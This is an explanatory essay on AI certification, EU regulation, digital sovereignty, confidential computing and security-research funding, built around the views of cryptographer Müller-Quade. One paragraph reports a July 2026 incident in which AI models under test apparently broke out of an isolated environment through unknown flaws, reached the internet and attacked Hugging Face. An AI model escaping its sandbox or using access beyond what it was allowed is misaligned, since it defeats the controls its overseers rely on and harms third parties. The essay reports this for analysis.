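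Müller-Quade and Sadeghi disagree less than this suggests. Müller-Quade is talking about one listener who gets a song he doesn't like, and Sadeghi about what millions of people read before an election. Similar software may do both jobs, but if criticality depends on the use, the two uses can be rated differently. The 2021 white paper also counts threats to the stability of democracy as harm, and notes that harm to society can exceed the sum of the harms to individuals. Suppose a news feed changes the vote of one user in 1,000. The harm to any single user is small, but among 40 million voters the feed would change 40,000 votes. Sadeghi's interview contains no measurement of the real effect, so how critical these feeds are remains an empirical question.

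They do differ over how easily anyone can foresee the harm. Müller-Quade's example is an algorithm that makes a mistake, while a news feed can do the damage Sadeghi fears when it works as its owner intended. Certifiers would miss this harm unless someone had already thought of it and written it into the requirements. In the 2021 paper, co-author Peter Dabrock, a theologian and ethicist, warns that criticality ratings could create a false sense of security. He thinks such a rating can at best assess a system's technical properties in advance and for one field of use. He puts more weight on liability and on people's ability to check quickly how others use their data.

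The EU's Digital Services Act has since taken another approach to large platforms. Those with more than 45 million users in the EU must assess every year the risks their services pose, including to elections, and pay for an independent audit. This suits Sadeghi's concern better than certifying the algorithm would, because the auditors can look at what happened after millions of people used it.

### Models with no fixed use

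Müller-Quade himself gave a good argument against relying on a system's intended use. On 25 March 2022, he explained in acatech's *Artificial Intelligence* that misuse need not involve hacking. Someone could use an unmodified autonomous car for an attack, or use a system that recognises toxins for safety reasons to develop worse ones. He wanted developers to build in precautions that detect and prevent such uses, or at least make them much harder. The toxin detector may seem mainly beneficial when judged by its purpose, and the criticality paper he had co-written four months earlier expressly excludes deliberate misuse from its assessment.

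For general-purpose models, the exception is the normal case. The model that Calif used to find a flaw in PHP can also translate a letter or explain a tax form, and its developer does not know in advance which of these a customer will want. Finished products can still be sorted by use. A hospital that builds a diagnostic tool on such a model could have the tool certified, and the 2021 paper would require a new assessment whenever somebody combines two AI systems. But if the developer updates the underlying model, every certified product that relies on it may change on the same day. Müller-Quade's complaint about slow certification applies much more strongly here.

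The AI Act therefore adds rules for the models themselves, which have applied since August 2025. Developers must document their models and publish a summary of the training data. The Act presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Developers of such models must also test them for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The amount of computation is a rough measure of what a model can do, and it becomes less accurate as developers get more ability out of the same computation. But regulators can apply it before anyone knows how the model will be used. No statement by Müller-Quade on these rules has turned up.

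Judging an AI system by its use can miss risks, as an incident in July 2026 shows. According to Das Informatik-Magazin, new OpenAI models were undergoing a performance test in an isolated environment when they found previously unknown flaws in it, gained access to the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. There was no customer and no application whose criticality anyone could have rated.

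Isolating a program under test is also a familiar protection mechanism of the kind Müller-Quade recommends, and here it failed. An examiner can check all of the car's distance rule because it fits on a few lines, whereas a test environment contains a lot of ordinary software with the usual flaws. For his proposal to work against a system that can search for flaws by itself, "well-understood" has to mean small enough to check completely.

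Sowa concludes that AI needs robust tests and audits. After the incident, the British government recommended that organisations improve their security, for example by joining its certification scheme Cyber Essentials. Sowa agrees with the advice but thinks it is no longer enough, because existing software has so many old flaws. Stefan Wrobel and Maximilian Poretschkin of the Fraunhofer institute IAIS describe in the 2021 paper how examiners should assess an AI system. They first define the system and its intended use, then derive the requirements from that use, and finally review the development records and test the system's important properties.

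With a general-purpose model, examiners get stuck at the first step because they can never list all its uses. They can examine a sample of likely uses and some especially dangerous ones, such as writing exploits. According to acatech, *KI-Systeme schützen, Missbrauch verhindern*, a joint white paper by Beyerer and Müller-Quade, recommends that independent bodies keep checking selected AI systems for weak points after approval. This would help somewhat by letting examiners add unforeseen uses to their list.

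## Digital sovereignty and public money for security research

Digital sovereignty is the ability of a state, company or person to choose, control and replace the digital technology they depend on. It includes protection against a supplier raising the price of a product or withdrawing it. An independent examiner can tell a hospital whether a foreign AI model is safe enough to use, but cannot provide this protection. Müller-Quade signed the Karlsruhe Manifesto for Digital Sovereignty at the ZKM on 9 October 2026.

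### The Karlsruhe Manifesto

The manifesto comes from karlsruhe.digital, an initiative of local businesses, research institutions, public administration and cultural bodies. The initiative is worried about monopolistic platforms, opaque AI systems and geopolitical uncertainty, and sets out twelve fields of action. According to KIT, the signatories call for stronger European expertise in key technologies, open and secure digital ecosystems, and consistent attention to data protection and IT security.

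KIT describes the signatories only as representatives of research, business, politics and civil society. In the ComputerBase forum post *Karlsruher Manifest zur Digitalen Souveränität*, the user tarifa (2026) counts 18 companies and institutions and lists six of the twelve fields: IT security, control over data, open source, cryptography, fair digital systems and "exit capability", the ability to leave a supplier. A forum post is weak evidence, so the number and the list are provisional.

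karlsruhe.digital's announcement of the event, *Kompetenzstandort für Digitale Souveränität*, asked readers what they would do if they suddenly lost their email account, credit card or other digital services, and promised a roadmap with further measures in 2026. The published summaries give no budget, deadline or responsible body, and the demands are so broad that almost anyone could endorse them. The initiative also aims to develop Karlsruhe as a centre of expertise in digital sovereignty.

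KIT attributes one claim to Müller-Quade himself, that trustworthy digital infrastructure and secure technology are the foundation of digital sovereignty. This claim is narrower than the manifesto and easier to test. PHP is free software that anyone may inspect, change and keep using, so no foreign company can take it away from a German authority. PHP2Shell still forced authorities offline, which supports his claim.

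A secure service can still become unavailable. In Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie's *Merz rollt Amazon und NVIDIA den roten Teppich aus* (2026), Markus Beckedahl, who shared a panel with Müller-Quade in 2025, and Joris Leander Kanowski point to the temporary shutdown of Anthropic's AI models and the throttling of the satellite internet service Starlink for Ukraine. Better encryption would not have prevented either disruption. Sovereignty needs security, as Müller-Quade holds, but it also needs a reliable supplier or a replacement.

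### Computing on data without seeing it

His group's work on medical data shows what security technology can contribute. Suppose a hospital wants to run an AI program on its patients' scans but has to rent the computers. Ordinary encryption protects the scans while they are being sent and stored, but the rented machine normally has to decrypt them to compute on them, and the operator could then read them. If the operator is an American company, US authorities may also be able to demand the scans, because the CLOUD Act of 2018 covers data that such companies store abroad.

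A cryptographic enclave closes this gap. KASTEL showed one on 2 October, when Jeremias Mechler demonstrated it on Kaapana, a platform of the German Cancer Research Center. KIT does not describe the design, but enclaves generally work as follows. The processor encrypts the enclave's memory with a key that stays on the chip, so neither the operating system nor the data centre's staff can read it. Before the hospital sends any data, the processor computes a fingerprint of the program in the enclave and signs it with a key certified by the manufacturer. The hospital sends the key that decrypts the scans only if the signature is valid and the fingerprint matches that of the program it has approved.

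This check is called remote attestation. On the same day at KASTEL, Paul Georg Wagner demonstrated it for industrial systems, where it protects the controls against tampered devices.

The hospital therefore keeps control of its data, and the operator holds only encrypted scans. If ordered to hand them over, the operator could provide nothing readable. But the hospital still has to trust the program it approved, because even correct results can reveal private information. Anyone who sees the number of cancer patients before and after the hospital adds one person's record can tell whether that person has cancer.

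The hospital also has to trust the chip. A dishonest manufacturer could vouch for an enclave that does not exist, and researchers have repeatedly extracted secrets from commercial enclaves. Juliane Krämer, who joined KASTEL on 1 October 2026, works on the physical security of cryptographic systems, including attacks that work out a chip's key from its power consumption.

Müller-Quade and Mechler have tried to reduce the need to trust the hardware. In 2023, on a boat trip at the end of the 72nd Lindau Nobel Laureate Meeting, they presented a method for computing on private data that uses hardware without fully trusting it. KIT does not explain the protocol, but secret sharing, an older technique that may differ from theirs, shows how this is possible.

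Suppose two hospitals want to know how many patients with a rare disease they have together, but neither wants to reveal its own number. The first has 120 and the second has 85. Two machines, A and B, do the adding, and only the last three digits of any sum are kept. The first hospital sends a random number, 734, to A and sends 386 to B, because 734 + 386 = 1,120, which ends in 120. The second sends 291 to A and 794 to B, which add up to 1,085. A adds its two numbers and keeps 025, while B keeps 180. Together these give 205, the correct total, although each machine has received only random-looking numbers.

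An attacker who wants the hospitals' figures now has to break into both machines. If each machine has a 5% chance of being breached in a given year, and the breaches are independent, the chance that both are breached that year is 0.25%. If both use the same processor, a single flaw may expose both, and the risk can rise back to nearly 5%. The hospitals would therefore want chips from two manufacturers, which is possible only if the market offers a choice.

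Secret sharing adds little overhead to addition, but multiplication requires the machines to exchange extra messages. A large AI model needs billions of multiplications, so an enclave is usually much faster.

Neither technique makes the hospital independent. Data centres mostly buy processors with enclaves from American companies such as Intel, AMD and Nvidia. An operator who cannot read the scans can still switch off the machine, and if the hospital also rents the AI model, the model's supplier can withdraw it. Enclaves do make it easier to switch operators, because the hospital can choose from more operators when it doesn't have to trust them with its data.

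KIT gives no measurements of speed or security for either presentation. Both reached people close to KASTEL's funders. Mechler presented to a delegate of the Helmholtz Association in October, and on the boat Petra Olschowski, the science minister of Baden-Württemberg, was particularly interested in the software.

### Who pays for KASTEL

From 2011, KASTEL was a competence centre that depended on project grants from the federal research ministry. Researchers have to reapply for such grants every few years. KASTEL's core programme later moved into the Helmholtz Association, which instead allocates its basic funding for seven years at a time, after outside experts have reviewed the research. The federal government provides about 90% of this funding and the states provide the rest.

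The current funding period runs from January 2021 through 2027. Its start fits KASTEL's date for the move better than KIT's. The funding is permanent in that KASTEL no longer depends on successive grants, but the next review will affect how much it gets from 2028. No official total for either phase has turned up, so it is unclear how much the move was worth financially.

The federal government also pays for individual projects. Its research programme on IT security, *Digital. Sicher. Souverän.* ("digital, secure, sovereign"), started in 2021 with about €350 million planned until 2026. No dated call by Müller-Quade for more research money was found, for this programme or any other. In 2019 he said that future-proof encryption still needed research, without asking for a budget.

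There is a good case for publicly funding security research, whether or not Müller-Quade has made it. Suppose a better method of checking PHP would cost €1 million to develop and would save each of 10,000 companies €1,000. Together they would save €10 million, but no single company would spend €1 million to save €1,000. Long-term work is also hard to fund privately. When Müller-Quade took up long-term security in 2003, few customers would have paid for protection against a computer that nobody had built. Publicly paid researchers are also freer to publish flaws in a product than the company that sells it.

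This argument supports security research in general. It does not show how public money should be divided between research centres and the people who maintain PHP, or why any of it should go to Karlsruhe. Müller-Quade leads an institution that would benefit, so the judgement of people with nothing to gain should carry more weight than his on these questions.

On 17 June 2026, Germany and France published a joint definition of digital sovereignty, described in the German digital ministry's press release *Deutschland und Frankreich präsentieren gemeinsame Definition von digitaler Souveränität* (BMDS, 2026). The two governments count cybersecurity among the key technologies in which Europe needs leading research. They also ask the European Commission to require privacy-enhancing technologies, such as enclaves and secret sharing, as part of protecting the most sensitive data. But their paper is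 not legally binding and expressly creates no duty to invest.

In July 2026, BSI president Claudia Plattner, Fritzi Köhler-Geib of the Bundesbank's executive board and Hesse's digital minister, Kristina Sinemus, published *Impuls zur Stärkung digitaler Souveränität in Deutschland und Europa*. The paper recommends that Europe concentrate on five technologies: chips, cloud computing, AI, quantum computing and robotics. IT security is not among them, although Plattner heads the federal office responsible for it.

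They propose €50–100 million for research on new kinds of chips, and €2–4 billion in private or public capital for mass-producing photonic chips, which work with light. They score each measure from 1 to 5. The chip research gets a 5 for feasibility, but only a 1 for its short-term effect on sovereignty and a 3 for its long-term effect. They do not explain how they arrived at the scores. Hessisches Ministerium für Digitalisierung und Innovation (2026), Sinemus's ministry, describes the paper as a way to coordinate existing efforts rather than a government programme or a list of demands.

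### Own technology, control or a way out

Few people in the German debate deny that the dependence is large. Köhler-Geib and colleagues write that Europe imported 80% of its IT infrastructure and technology in 2025. DIHK, the umbrella organisation of the German chambers of commerce, says in a position paper that non-European suppliers largely control cloud infrastructure, operating systems, AI frameworks and security products. The dependence on foreign security products is awkward for Müller-Quade's argument, because it means Europe imports much of what he calls the foundation.

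People disagree more about the remedy. Köhler-Geib and colleagues want Europe to own more of its technology, for example through an "AI Airbus", a joint company that would build a second leading European language model. But they expect no state to achieve a fully independent chip supply chain, even in the long term. For chips, they instead want Europe to identify where other countries depend on it and use those dependencies in trade talks.

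They also want the European Commission to negotiate framework contracts through which public institutions could buy cloud services, some with European suppliers and some with two or three American ones. They give the European contracts a 5 for their effect on sovereignty and the American ones a 4. Such a high score for the American contracts makes sense only if good terms matter nearly as much for sovereignty as ownership does. They would apply parts of the BSI's criteria for cloud services to the American suppliers, which could help secure such terms.

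The government's cooperation with Nvidia, announced on 19 October 2026, tested these ideas. Nvidia leads the market for chips used to train AI. According to Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie, the agreement is worth €300 million, but its exact terms were still unknown a day later. The government said the agreement would let companies train industrial AI with their own data. Press reports suggested that the money might subsidise the rent for an AI cloud run by Nvidia and Deutsche Telekom.

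Glauner, Ommer and colleagues (2026) gave their views in *Kooperation der Bundesregierung mit Nvidia und europäische KI-Souveränität* before the announcement, so they were judging the idea more than the contract. Patrick Glauner, a professor of AI in Deggendorf, thought doing without Nvidia was unrealistic for now but warned against confusing the partnership with sovereignty. He welcomed the prospect of companies adapting the models, running them themselves and keeping control of their data. Björn Ommer, who works on computer vision in Munich, called the deal a necessary bridge. He considered control over the operation, the data and the use of the computers decisive, even if the chips come from the United States.

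Ommer says that anyone who wants to shape AI independently must be able to run powerful computers, but Glauner considers capital, entrepreneurship and better regulation more urgent than computing power. Glauner also thinks that a few hundred million euros will not be enough to build up European suppliers.

The critics' position is closer to theirs than the headline about a red carpet suggests. Beckedahl and Kanowski accept that little works without Nvidia and do not want to keep its chips out of Germany. They object that the government is doing too little to create alternatives, and want it to diversify supply chains, keep competition open and make manufacturers responsible for security. Two weeks later, their colleagues wrote in the Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie's *KI als Gesellschaftspolitik* (2026) that dependence on the big technology companies was growing. Bergt (2026), in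 *Ergebnisse des letzten Digitalgipfels*, also reported criticism of how the government had carried out its 2025 promise to become less dependent on the United States. The 80% figure covers a single year, so it cannot show whether the dependence has grown.

Which remedy is best depends on what one fears. For the hospital with the scans, the main options compare roughly like this:

| What goes wrong | Enclave on rented computers | Own data centre with foreign chips | Second supplier kept ready |
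|---|---|---|---|
| The cloud operator tries to read the data | Protects, if chip and program are sound | Protects, as there is no outside operator | Does not help |
| The cloud operator ends the service | Does not help | The hospital carries on | The hospital switches |
| The manufacturer stops delivering chips | Does not help | The hospital carries on until the chips need replacing | Helps if the second supplier uses other chips |
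| Somebody finds a serious flaw in the chip | The data may be exposed | The data may be exposed | Helps if the second supplier uses other chips |

European chips would protect the hospital against a foreign delivery stop, but they would have flaws too. The Franco-German definition covers all these approaches, and under it strength in one area can compensate for weakness in another, depending on the context. That is risky, because excellent data protection does not help a hospital whose operator has ended the service. The two governments limit the problem by demanding more in more critical cases, much as Müller-Quade would reserve certificates for the systems that could do the most harm.

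No statement by Müller-Quade on the Nvidia deal has turned up. His research on using hardware without fully trusting it suggests some sympathy for Ommer's position, since this approach is most useful to people who have to buy their hardware from others. It would also work best with chips from several independent manufacturers, and the government would have to help create that choice, as Beckedahl and Kanowski demand.
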